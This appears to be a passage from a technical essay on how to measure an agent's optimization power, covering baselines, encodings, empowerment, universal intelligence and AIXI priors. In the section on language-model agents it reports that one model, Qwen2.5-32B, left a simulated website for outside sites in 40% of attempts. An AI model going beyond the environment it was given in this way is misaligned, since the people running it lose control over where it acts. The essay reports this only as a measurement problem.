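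If the answer must not depend on the scale of the cubes, every doubling of the side has to be equally likely. Sides, areas and volumes then give the same score, but that score depends on an arbitrary choice of smallest cube. There are infinitely many doublings between 0 and 2 cm, so the probabilities can't add up to 1 without a smallest cube. If the smallest side is 1/8 cm, three of the four doublings are at or below 1 cm, and the agent that wants small cubes scores 0.42 bits. If the smallest side is 1/128 cm, seven of the eight doublings are at or below 1 cm, and the agent scores 0.19 bits.

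Critics doubt that invariance settles even Bertrand's problem. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel argued in 2007 that Jaynes had solved a narrower problem than the one Bertrand posed. The physicist Alon Drory argued in 2015 that the same symmetries can yield any of Bertrand's three answers, depending on the procedure that selects the chord. Drory's objection seems more damaging for measures of optimization, because if the right weights depend on the selection procedure, they can't be derived from the geometry of the outcome space.

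### Repeated runs

Results that occur over time can be counted as separate outcomes or as one combined outcome. The mechanical solver scores 6 bits for two eight-state puzzles either way, provided that the two results would have been independent without the solver. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that Deep Blue's programmers had to build it only once, while the program had to optimize each game separately. Counting the programmers' one-time choice instead of each game can give a different score. Suppose they were choosing among eight puzzle-solving machines, each of which always leaves the puzzle in a different one of the eight states. Picking the right machine is worth 3 bits, even if it goes on to solve a thousand puzzles.

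Bundling also changes how failures count. Suppose each puzzle is either solved or not, and a solver succeeds on one of ten. If we score the puzzles separately, the success adds 3 bits and the nine failures add nothing, so the total is 3 bits. If we treat the ten puzzles as one outcome and rank it by the number solved, the score is only 0.44 bits, because a random guesser would solve at least one about 74% of the time.

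Adding separate scores therefore gives guessers too much credit. Someone who guesses at random has an expected score of 0.375 bits per puzzle, or 375 bits over a thousand puzzles. If the puzzles are scored as a bundle, the guesser's expected total never exceeds about 1.44 bits, however many puzzles there are. Bundling seems better for judging ability, provided that the ranking of bundles reflects what the solver was trying to do.

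### Lotteries as outcomes

Stuart Armstrong showed that when an agent controls only the probabilities of outcomes, their average score can be a poor guide to how good the gamble is. For example, if eight equally likely states have utilities from 0 to 7, an even chance of the best and the fourth best scores an average of 2 bits, the same as a guarantee of the second best. If the best state's utility rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than the guarantee, but both still score 2 bits because the ranking of the states hasn't changed. If the second-best state's utility then rises to just below ten trillion, the guarantee becomes far better than the gamble, and both still score 2 bits.

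The alternative is to treat each gamble as an outcome and rank gambles by expected utility. Armstrong found that this creates a new problem. If all gambles have equal weight, the gamble that guarantees the best state is a single point in a continuous space, so it scores infinitely many bits.

For the coin, a gamble is now a chance of heads from 0 to 1. If all chances have equal weight, an agent that reduces the chance of heads to 1% scores 6.6 bits, and one that reduces it to one in a million scores 19.9. The precautions taken by the AI with the Dyson sphere now raise its score too.

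However, these scores depend heavily on how finely we divide the failures. Suppose one of eight states is good and the other seven are equally worthless. A gamble assigns a probability to each of the eight states, and the share of gambles that give the good state at least a 99% chance is 0.01^7. Reaching such a gamble scores 46.5 bits. Merging the seven worthless states into one lowers the score to 6.6 bits, even though the agent is indifferent between them.

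### Counting the results an agent can tell apart

Another approach is to let the agent's own senses decide which outcomes are different. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined a measure of how much influence an agent has over what it will later perceive. The agent performs a sequence of actions A and then gets a sensor reading S:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

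The *mutual information* I(A; S) is the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing the actions at random, which is the *channel capacity* from actions to sensors. It uses no preference ordering or success set, so it describes what an agent could bring about, whatever the agent wants. If every action has a predictable effect, empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

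Klyubin and colleagues recognized that someone has to decide when two results differ. In their example, a page looks the same whether the reader turned it with the left hand or the right, but the reader sees and feels a different hand moving. They treated results as different only if the agent perceives a difference.

An agent on a large open grid can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right at each step. After four steps, it could be in any of 41 cells.

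| What the sensor reports | Distinguishable results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Color of the current cell, as on a chessboard | 2 | 1 bit |
| Left of, on or right of the starting column | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Exact cell | 41 | 5.36 bits |
| Exact cell and a random number from 1 to 1,000 | 41 | 5.36 bits |
| The whole route | 625 | 9.29 bits |

In the fourth row, the sensor has 41,000 possible readings, but the random number adds no bits to empowerment because it carries no information about the agent's actions. This is an advantage over counting outcomes. Empowerment also cannot exceed 9.29 bits, however fine the sensor, because there are only 5^4 = 625 sequences of four actions.

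Below that ceiling, empowerment depends heavily on the sensor. In the 2005 experiments, the grid contained a source that emitted a signal, and an evolutionary algorithm designed sensors with at most 20 possible readings. An agent starting at the source reached 4.322 bits, which is log2 20, the most that such a sensor allows. A second experiment used a fixed sensor with 16 readings and let the agent's movements evolve. Far from the source, empowerment was only 2.807 bits, but when the researchers allowed longer jumps, it reached 4 bits at all six starting positions, the maximum for that sensor. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction to the subject also titled *Empowerment*, describe it as a measure of both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control, so a better sensor can raise an agent's score even if the agent has gained no new influence over the world.

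### Empowerment of language model agents

The counting problem is especially severe for an agent that perceives the world through text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" are different strings for the same situation. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) addresses this with a method called EELMA, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. It then trains a neural network to predict later observations from the current one, with and without knowledge of the agent's action. The improvement in prediction from knowing the action gives an estimate of the mutual information. This measure uses the actions the agent actually takes, whereas the 2005 definition uses the best possible mixture of actions.

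The researchers tested EELMA on a small grid world and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods, where they could calculate the true values, and had a language model reword the descriptions. Treating each wording as a separate state gave typical errors of 0.302 bits in the grid world and 0.438 in the puzzle, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 for EELMA. The larger errors are serious because they exceed the average values for agents that reasoned step by step, which were only 0.19 bits in a similar grid world and 0.29 in the puzzle. With unlimited data, random rewording would do no harm, for the same reason that the random number in the table adds nothing. With limited data, each wording appears too rarely to estimate its probability.

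Song and colleagues also asked whether empowerment tracks success at tasks. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, they compared four models on four kinds of site. On three of them, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, but on the shopping site there was no clear relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, although simpler measures of how varied an agent's behavior was did no better than 0.16. The estimates also picked out important moments. In a version of the site where agents had to find a password and log in, typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, compared with −0.112 for an invalid one. (True mutual information is never negative. The minus sign comes from the approximation.)

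The failures show that merging paraphrases solves only part of the problem. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the simulated Reddit for outside websites in 40% of its attempts, and the variety of pages it reached inflated its score. In a test of customer-service agents, three sizes of Qwen2.5 ranked in the expected order on airline tasks, with 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits from smallest to largest. On retail tasks, where all three nearly always failed, the order reversed because the smaller models made many different invalid requests and got many different error messages. EELMA counts these messages as influence because they differ in meaning and depend on the agent's actions. Treating every error message as the same outcome would remove this inflation, but it would require judging which differences matter for the task, and empowerment was appealing because it didn't require that judgment.

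## Changing how outcomes are encoded

To count outcomes, we usually count their descriptions, such as strings of letters, lists of settings or computer programs. If every outcome has exactly one description, the notation makes no difference. We can call eight states 0 to 7 or 000 to 111, and the best one still scores 3 bits. (For continuous quantities such as the sides and volumes of cubes, the baseline probabilities have to change along with the notation.)

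The score can change if some outcomes have more descriptions than others. Cells build proteins from 20 amino acids, and each amino acid corresponds to one or more three-letter words in DNA. Of the 64 possible words, six stand for leucine, one stands for methionine and three mean "stop". If we give equal weight to the 21 meanings (the 20 amino acids and "stop"), hitting any particular one scores 4.39 bits. If we give equal weight to the 64 words, hitting leucine scores 3.42 bits and hitting methionine scores 6 bits.

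An encoding can also make a search easier or harder without changing any counts. Suppose eight states, numbered 0 (worst) to 7 (best), have ordinary binary codes, and a simple solver changes one digit at a time and keeps any improvement. It always reaches 111, because turning a 0 into a 1 always gives a higher number. If the codes of the best and worst states are swapped, a solver that starts at 110, the second-best state, is stuck, because 010, 100 and 111 are all worse. The best state still scores 3 bits, but this solver can no longer reach it from four of the eight starting points.

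### Four encodings of one problem

*Easily Searched Encodings for Number Partitioning* (Ruml, Ngo and colleagues, 1994) measured how much the encoding matters in practice. Number partitioning means dividing a list of numbers into two groups whose totals are as close as possible. The best quick method at the time, the Karmarkar-Karp heuristic, puts the two largest numbers in opposite groups, replaces them with their difference and repeats. For the list 6, 5, 4, 4, 3 it leaves a difference of 2, although an even split exists, since 6 + 5 = 4 + 4 + 3.

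The researchers combined four encodings with four search methods: blind guessing, hill climbing, a version of hill climbing with a population of 1,000 candidates, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a setback. Each combination had 100 runs of 30,000 candidates on the same list of 100 numbers. With the population method, which was usually the best, the average results were as follows:

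| Encoding | What a code specifies | Difference between totals, compared with the heuristic's |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The group each number belongs to | Over 1,000 times larger |
| Greedy decoder | The order in which numbers join the group with the smaller total | Up to 100 times larger |
| Index rules | Which pairs the heuristic puts in opposite groups | Up to 10 times larger |
| Prepartitioning | Which numbers the heuristic must keep together | About 100 times smaller |

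Switching search methods changed the final difference by a factor of 10 to 100, while switching encodings changed it by a factor of up to ten million. All four encodings can represent the best solution, but two of them, the greedy decoder and the index rules, can't represent some bad ones, such as putting every number in the same group.

Most of the improvement from the better encodings came from reweighting, which made a random code much more likely to describe a good solution. Even blind guessing, which can't benefit from a smoother search path, did about a million times better with prepartitioning than with the direct encoding. Ruml and colleagues also checked whether neighboring codes had similar results. In the direct encoding, the correlation between neighbors was 0.72 overall, but it fell to 0.002 once they excluded the very worst solutions.

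The reweighting greatly lowers measured optimization power. Under the direct encoding, a random code has roughly one chance in 67 million of matching the heuristic's result, so that result scores about 26 bits. Under prepartitioning, the best of 30,000 blind guesses typically beats the heuristic, so the same result scores at most about 15 bits. The direct encoding seems better for scoring the solution itself, because every division of the numbers has exactly two codes (swapping the groups gives the other one). The lower score is closer to what the search method had left to do after the researchers designed the encoding.

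The good solutions in the index-rules and prepartitioning encodings also clustered around the heuristic's own solution. When the researchers restricted blind guessing to that neighborhood, which they could identify before the search began, it did as well as any other search method they tested.

### Measuring the fraction in letters, programs and RNA

In most of these examples, someone has to calculate or guess the share of good outcomes, but biologists can sometimes measure it by making random molecules and testing them. Functional information uses the same formula as optimization power and ranks configurations by how well they perform a chosen function, so a molecule can score high for binding one target and zero for another. If no configuration can perform the function, functional information is undefined.

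*Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* begins with ten-letter messages that report a fire at the corner of Main and Maple. FIREONMAIN would bring the fire department, and so might versions with spelling mistakes. The paper supposes that about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible strings would work, and gives the result as about 36 bits. (The exact figure for 1,000 strings is 37.)

Lengthening the strings can leave this score unchanged or lower it. If ten more letters follow the message and the fire department ignores them, the numbers of working and possible strings both grow by a factor of 26^10, so the score stays at 37 bits. If the message can appear anywhere in a 20-letter string, it has 11 possible positions, and the score falls to about 33.6 bits. Allowing strings of different lengths makes little difference by itself, because about 96% of all strings of up to ten letters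 have exactly ten letters.

Enlarging the alphabet can have a similar effect. Adding 26 symbols that nobody can read to the English alphabet doubles the choices at each position, which raises the score of a ten-letter message by 10 bits. If the new symbols are lowercase letters that everyone can read, the number of working messages grows by the same factor as the number of possible messages, so the score doesn't change. The maximum score for a string of n symbols is n times the base-2 logarithm of the alphabet's size, which is 4.7 bits per letter for English and 2 for RNA, which has four letters.

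The second example is Avida, a simulated world of small computer programs that can copy themselves and evolve. The researchers generated programs at random from 26 instructions instead of evolving them. Among programs about 100 instructions long, roughly one in 1,000 could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation, so this ability corresponds to about 10 bits. Shorter programs were less likely to have it, and none with fewer than five instructions did.

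In ten million random programs of 300 instructions, the number of times a program performed a particular logical operation had gaps just above 48 and 58. The gaps appeared in every repetition of the experiment, which suggests that the programs work in several unrelated ways, each with its own maximum. In a separate test of addition, the first large gap came at 19 executions for programs of 100 instructions and at 69 for programs of 500. This method can't measure the rarest abilities, because a sample of ten million can't measure scores much above 23 bits, and a single program out of all possible 300-instruction programs would score about 1,410 bits.

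For RNA, the paper draws on experiments by Carothers and colleagues (2004), who searched random RNA molecules for ones that bind to GTP, a small molecule found in cells, and found 11 distinct classes. Molecules that bound ten times as strongly took about 10 more bits to specify, so they were about 1,000 times rarer. This result is based on physical measurements of binding, so it is much less arbitrary than the result for the fire messages, but it still depends on the assumption that every random sequence is equally likely.

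Researchers disagree about a shortcut for natural proteins, which is to align the known members of a protein family and measure how much each position varies. A position with the same amino acid in every member counts for log2 20 = 4.32 bits, and one where all 20 are equally common counts for 0 bits. But relatives share amino acids partly because they inherited them from a common ancestor, not because no others would work. An alignment also leaves out unrelated proteins that do the same job, just as an alignment of one class of GTP-binding RNA would miss the other ten. Both problems make the estimate too high. Adding up the positions separately lowers it, because this counts as functional some combinations of amino acids that would fail together, even though each amino acid works in some member. The estimate isn't a reliable upper or lower bound.

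### Weighting by program length

Programs can describe almost anything, including an outcome, a strategy or a whole environment. If we generate a program by flipping a coin for each bit, a program of length ℓ has probability 2^-ℓ. As long as no program is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most 1, so they give finite scores even for infinite spaces. They are also higher for anything with a short description. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x. It depends on the *reference machine*, which is the programming language or universal computer that runs the program.

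Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used these weights to define machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their score for an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward stays within a fixed limit, and V is the agent's expected total reward there. Unlike optimization power, this score is an average reward and doesn't involve a success set. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so simple environments dominate.

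The *invariance theorem* limits how much the reference machine matters. For any two suitable machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \leq c \quad \text{for every } x$$

The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of Lisp and Python, whose program lengths can differ by at most a fixed number of bits. The theorem doesn't apply to every universal machine. For example, a machine that accepts programs only as long rows of 1s can still run any program, but its programs are far longer.

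A constant difference matters little when x is very long, because c is then a tiny fraction of K(x), but it can reverse rankings in Legg and Hutter's formula, where K is in the exponent. Suppose agent A earns a reward of 1 in one environment and nothing in another, and agent B does the reverse. On one machine, the shortest programs for these environments are 10 and 12 bits long, so A scores four times as much as B. On another machine, the lengths differ from these by at most 3 bits, at 13 and 11, and B scores four times as much as A.

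Changing machines can multiply or divide each score by up to 2^c. The theorem therefore guarantees that two agents keep their order only if one scores more than 4^c times as much as the other. With a 100-bit interpreter, that is a factor of about 10^60. No two agents' scores can differ by nearly that much, because some very simple environments give every agent the same reward whatever it does. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that a different machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the measure as free of subjective criteria.

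### Machines that reward any behavior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how bad the problem can get for AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, but by construction it has the highest possible universal intelligence if the same reference machine defines both the agent and the score.

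A *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any policy. For a chosen computable policy, such as always doing nothing, the prior gives half of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but permanently stops giving reward after the first deviation. An agent that follows the policy sees exactly what it would see if deviations had no penalty, so it never gets evidence against the penalty. It will deviate only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy. These weights are legitimate because mixing a computable environment into a universal set of weights produces another universal set.

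An AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can get an intelligence score arbitrarily close to the minimum when it is scored on a normal machine. AIXI can do just as badly if it stays the same and the scoring machine changes. For example, we can choose a scoring machine that puts 99% of the weight on an environment where AIXI's usual first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to the maximum forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

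Leike and Hutter also built an *indifference prior* for agents with a fixed lifetime. It scrambles the agent's actions with a random string before they reach the environment, so all actions have the same expected reward and every policy is optimal. Leike's later *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computation, from taking any action.

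One reply is that such machines are contrived, so we could require that the chosen machine and a normal one each need only a short interpreter to run the other's programs. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because each of its programs has at least as many bits as the agent's lifetime has steps. The requirement works less well against the dogmatic prior. If the agent deviates from the favored policy only when it expects less than 1% of the maximum reward, the rigged machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the normal machine's programs. For the normal machine to run the rigged machine's programs, the interpreter mainly has to describe the normal machine and the favored policy, and a policy like "do nothing" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter add that someone still has to choose which machine counts as normal.

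More exploration can fix some of AIXI's behavior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. This helps the agent discover that a threat was empty, but the score would still depend on the weights a machine gives to environments.

### A practical test on one machine

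The constructions above are worst cases, and an ordinary programming language might give sensible rankings. Legg and Veness's *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates random programs, runs each as an environment and averages the agent's rewards. Short programs come up more often, so the test doesn't need to calculate each environment's complexity.

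Their reference machine was BF, a language with only eight symbols, which they chose largely because nearly any string of symbols is a valid program. They added an instruction that produces randomness, stopped programs that ran too long, and discarded those that never read an input or wrote an output. They also used one random bit to determine whether to reverse all of an environment's rewards, so an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

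With 100,000 steps per environment, the agents ranked in the expected order. From worst to best, they were random choice, an agent that tracks the average reward of each action, three increasingly sophisticated versions of Q-learning (a standard learning method), and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20 made no qualitative difference.

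Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments. The simpler agents performed much as before, but MC-AIXI's scores differed. Changing the number of available actions also had some effect, contrary to the original report. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall, but noted that it depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings.

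These results are encouraging for small changes to BF, but they provide little evidence about other languages. Legg and Veness expected a Lisp-like machine to favor agents that are good with lists, and a machine like the logic-based language Prolog to favor agents that are good with logical rules. They acknowledged that they had tried only BF. Almost 40% of the environment programs were at most ten symbols long, so much of the score came from environments that happen to have very short programs in BF.

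### Agreeing on a simple machine

*Universal Intelligence* suggests limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by allowing it only a few internal states and symbols. This leaves less room to hide a threat or a favored policy inside the machine. Any such limit also leaves only finitely many machines, so in principle we could test an agent on all of them and report the range of scores. But counting states and symbols is only one way to describe machines, and different machines would be simple under another. Markus Müller tried to avoid this circularity by looking for the machines that other machines can simulate most easily. Leike and Hutter report that the attempt failed because the probabilities he needed don't exist.

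Work from 2026 mostly accepts that someone has to choose a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. People could still write programs in their favorite languages if they included an interpreter. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) fixes one machine for measuring descriptions and uses it to compare how much work the same goal takes from different starting states. Agreeing on a machine makes scores comparable, but the ranking still depends just as much on which machine is chosen.

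*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines disagreement over which machine to use by studying predictors trained on data from one machine's weights and tested on data from another's. The performance guarantee still holds, but an environment's test weight can be up to 4^c times its training weight, where c is the interpreter's length in bits. For a 10-bit interpreter, that is a factor of about a million, and interpreters for real languages are usually much longer.

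*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) requires any future definition of a "natural" machine to rule out arbitrary weights: if some class of machines is especially good for prediction, it can't allow them, because then it would include dogmatic priors. *Realism about the external world* (2026), which uses universal machines in a theory of physics, counts only predictions that hold for every universal machine. By that standard, universal intelligence couldn't rank any two computable agents that ever act differently under the dogmatic construction, since each can come close to the top score on a machine that favors it.

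### Counting policies instead of environments

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure that uses program length in a different way. It treats whole policies as the outcomes and weights them by simplicity. Suppose an agent follows policy π. For some goal U and some beliefs ζ about the environment, find the simplest policy that achieves the goal at least as well as π does. The agent's score is

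$$g = K(\text{simplest policy that does as well}) - K(U) - D(\zeta)$$

where D(ζ) is the KL divergence between a standard simplicity-weighted prior and the beliefs, and we choose the goal and beliefs that make g as large as possible. If the goal and beliefs are fixed, this is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power. The policies that do at least as well form the success set, and the simplest of them accounts for much of its total weight.

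Subtracting K(U) prevents high scores for made-up goals, like the one in Yudkowsky's example of the 30 coin flips. Describing the goal of doing exactly what the agent did takes about as many bits as describing the behavior, so the score is close to zero. The term D(ζ) similarly lowers the score for strange beliefs, such as believing in a threat of endless punishment for disobedience.

"Find the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is a short program if the beliefs are computable, even if running it would take longer than the age of the universe. If the measure counted only program length, even a perfect chess player would score almost nothing. One version of Kosoy's measure therefore also counts time and memory. It uses the logarithm of the running time, so trying 2^n possibilities adds about as much as n extra bits of program. Another version ignores running time but allows beliefs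 that no program can compute exactly. The first seems more useful for real agents, although someone has to decide how to weight program length, time and memory.

Changing the reference machine shifts g by at most a constant, because K now appears as a number of bits instead of an exponent. If each score can shift by up to 1,000 bits, two agents that are 5,000 bits apart keep their order, but two that are 50 bits apart might not. Kosoy's measure can therefore be used to compare agents with very different scores on any reasonable machine, which universal intelligence can't. Comparing agents with similar scores would still require agreement on the machine.

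## Choosing what would have happened without the optimizer

Weights based on program length depend on a choice of programming language. A more direct fix is to replace the count of outcomes with the probability, under a baseline distribution, of doing at least as well without the optimizer. Splitting an outcome then leaves the score unchanged, as in the die example, and so does adding outcomes that have zero baseline probability.

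A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme example of how added outcomes can distort a count. Suppose the list contains one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways, and the ordering ranks the first one highest. With a million ways to break physics, counting gives 19.9 bits to anything, even a rock, because physics still holds. If broken physics has zero probability in the baseline, the success set has probability 1 and the rock scores 0.

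Outcomes with a small baseline probability still affect the scores slightly. Adding a worse outcome with a probability of 1% raises the score of every outcome above it by about 0.01 bits. As with counting, overlooking a better outcome can cause a much larger error.

### A robot in an untidy room

In the same discussion, Matt MacDermott imagined a robot that tidies a room. The room has only two possible states, tidy and untidy, and without the robot its chance of being tidy is 1/2,048. The robot tidies it and scores 11 bits.

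"Without the robot" can mean several things. The table compares MacDermott's baseline with two others. The probabilities in the second and third rows are made up.

| What takes the robot's place | Chance of a tidy room | Score for tidying it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2,048 | 11 bits |
| The same robot moving at random | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| An ordinary cleaner | 9/10 | 0.15 bits |

The first baseline measures the effect of the whole machine. The second measures what the control program adds to the wheels and arms. Of the 11 bits, 5 therefore come from having a moving machine in the room and 6 from controlling it well. The third compares the robot with a person who could do the job instead. With only two possible states, no robot can score above 0.15 bits against the cleaner. A finer ordering would allow higher scores. For example, if faster cleaning ranks higher and only one cleaner in 500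 would finish as quickly as the robot, the robot scores about 9 bits.

Even the first row needs more detail. If the owner would have tidied the room herself half the time, the robot scores only 1 bit. Replacing the optimizer with nothing can make success impossible. If Deep Blue makes no moves, it loses on time, so its baseline chance of winning is 0 and any win scores infinitely many bits. With random legal moves as the baseline, a win would get a finite but enormous score, and with another grandmaster's moves, it would get a small one.

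Yudkowsky noticed in *Measuring Optimization Power* that people tend to use something like the cleaner baseline without realizing it. An "obvious" solution doesn't impress them because their own minds produce it without apparent effort, even though a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. He thought this partly explained why people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress. They were comparing programs with human common sense instead of random noise, and the programs did worse than common sense.

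### Does the score depend on the observer?

Garrett Baker, another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected to using prior probabilities at all. Learning how a system works would then seem to make it less of an optimizer, because its results become less surprising. A programmer who knows exactly which outcome an algorithm will reach would have to give it a score of zero.

One reply is to measure how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if there were no optimizer. The programmer may know everything about the robot, but this doesn't make the room any more likely to tidy itself. Learning more about the room can raise or lower the score. The robot's score would rise from 11 bits to about 20 if the observer learned that the room's chance of being tidy without the robot was one in a million, and it would fall to 1 bit if the observer learned about the tidy owner.

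The reply shows that knowledge doesn't reduce every score to zero. But two observers with different beliefs about the empty room will still give the same robot different scores. A third commenter compared this to a puzzle in thermodynamics. If entropy reflects an observer's uncertainty, then ice seems to melt because somebody becomes less certain of its state, which can't be right. One suggestion was to use Kolmogorov complexity, since an ice cube has a shorter description than the same water in liquid form, regardless of what anyone believes. This measure doesn't depend on the observer, but it again depends on the choice of reference machine.

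MacDermott answered that the baseline can come from a controlled experiment. An experimenter sets up the messy room, puts the robot in it and records what happens, then sets up the room again without the robot and records what happens.

This is the best of the replies, because it replaces beliefs with measurements, but it requires more than one extra trial. If the second room is an exact copy and physics is deterministic, the room will stay untidy every time, so the baseline probability is 0 and the score is infinite. To get a probability between 0 and 1, the experimenter has to choose what to vary, such as the room, the day or the people who live there. Large scores also need a lot of data. If 100 rooms without a robot all stay untidy, the chance of a tidy room could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), so the experimenter can conclude only that the robot's score is at least 5.1 bits.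 Showing that it is at least 11 bits would take about 6,100 such rooms.

### Tacos in Berkeley and in the desert

The commenter who raised the puzzle about ice also argued that finding the right default is basically the entire problem. It is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a baseline can reflect this. If the chance of having a taco for dinner is 1/4 in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, then getting one scores 2 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. But to choose these numbers, we already need to know what makes tacos easy or hard to get, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

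The argument is convincing when somebody makes up the numbers, as in this example. It is weaker when data are available, since researchers could survey how many people in each place had a taco for dinner without explaining why. They would still have to decide which people to count, because a desert resident with a car and a phone has a much better chance of getting a taco than a stranded hiker.

The taco example also shows that we can't always set the baseline by just removing the agent. Without the hungry person, nobody would be in a position to have the taco, so the baseline has to put someone else in that person's place. The choice of substitute can change the score as much as the choice between Berkeley and the desert.

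### Forgetting the agent

A related problem arises when the observer already knows about the optimizer. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. Suppose the trip has ten intersections with three options at each, and only one route gets there on time. If the friend turned at random, the chance of arriving on time would be 1 in 59,049, so arriving on time scores 15.8 bits. But Yudkowsky knows that his friend is trying to reach the airport. If he therefore gives the friend a 99% chance of arriving on time and uses that as the baseline, the same trip scores about 0.01 bits.

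The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses this example in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). To get the larger score, Yudkowsky has to forget that his friend is a capable driver while keeping his other beliefs, such as those about the roads and the car. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector", because it has to identify what belongs to the agent before removing it. If so, we can use the measure to check whether something we have already picked out is an agent, but not to find agents in the first place.

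A commenter replied that people often set aside what they know about an optimizer. For example, we can judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation. Sometimes there is no such knowledge to set aside. A hiker who expects a forest over a hill but sees a grid of suburban houses had no optimizer in mind beforehand, so the hiker's earlier beliefs can serve as the baseline. Demski agreed that the operation is clear in many cases but doubted that it has a satisfying mathematical definition that doesn't already rely on detecting agents.

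The commenter also suggested averaging over every possible way the whole system could develop. The average would still include the optimizer, but the other possibilities would far outweigh it. This avoids drawing a boundary, but someone still has to choose a baseline by deciding how much weight each possible history gets.

Demski's objection matters most when researchers hope to discover agents inside a larger system, such as a neural network, and much less for the tidying robot, which has an off switch and a clear boundary. Demski's own proposal avoids the missing-agent baseline by comparing the agent with the observer. Roughly, we see something as an agent when we would adopt its beliefs or choices if we learned them. For example, if Bob has looked at a coin and Alice hasn't, Alice would adopt Bob's belief about how it landed. The commenter objected that children are clearly agents even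 though adults do nearly everything better.

### Uniform sampling as the baseline

With no information about what would otherwise happen, it is tempting to make every outcome equally likely. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, do this to measure how much a search benefits from knowledge of the problem. If random sampling finds the target with probability p and the actual search finds it with probability q, the search has

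$$\text{active information} = \log_2 \frac{q}{p}$$

Their example is a lock with five wheels of ten digits each, which has 100,000 combinations. Eight different guesses have an 8 in 100,000 chance of including the right combination, or 13.6 bits. If the guesser knows that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the chance rises to 8 in 3,125, or 8.6 bits. The difference of 5 bits is the active information. It can be negative, because someone who wrongly believes that the digits are odd does worse than a random guesser.

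If a search always succeeds, its active information equals the optimization power of hitting the target under a uniform baseline. The two measures differ for less reliable searches. A search that succeeds half the time at something with a baseline chance of 1/2,048 has 10 bits of active information but only 5.5 bits of expected optimization power, because each success counts for 11 bits and each failure for zero.

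Active information also depends on how many tries the baseline gets. In the lock example, the search and the baseline each get eight. Dembski and Marks also compare repeated random guesses with a single guess. Q guesses then have about log2 Q bits of active information, as long as success remains unlikely. For example, 1,024 random guesses have about 10 bits, which come solely from the number of guesses.

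The uniform baseline rests on the principle of indifference, which gives different answers when the same outcomes are described differently, as the cube factory showed. It also raises a search's score for regularities that would have been there without the search. According to Dembski and Marks, drawing letters and spaces at their usual English frequencies, instead of equally often, yields about 0.7 bits per character, or about 70 bits over 100 characters. The same search would score 0 against a baseline that produces characters at those frequencies.

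The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström had already criticized the uniform assumption in an earlier argument of Dembski's, which used the "no free lunch" theorems. According to these theorems, all search methods do equally well on average over every possible way of assigning values to the candidates. Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, points out that giving all these assignments equal probability amounts to drawing each candidate's value independently. Searching is then like looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled, face-down deck, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

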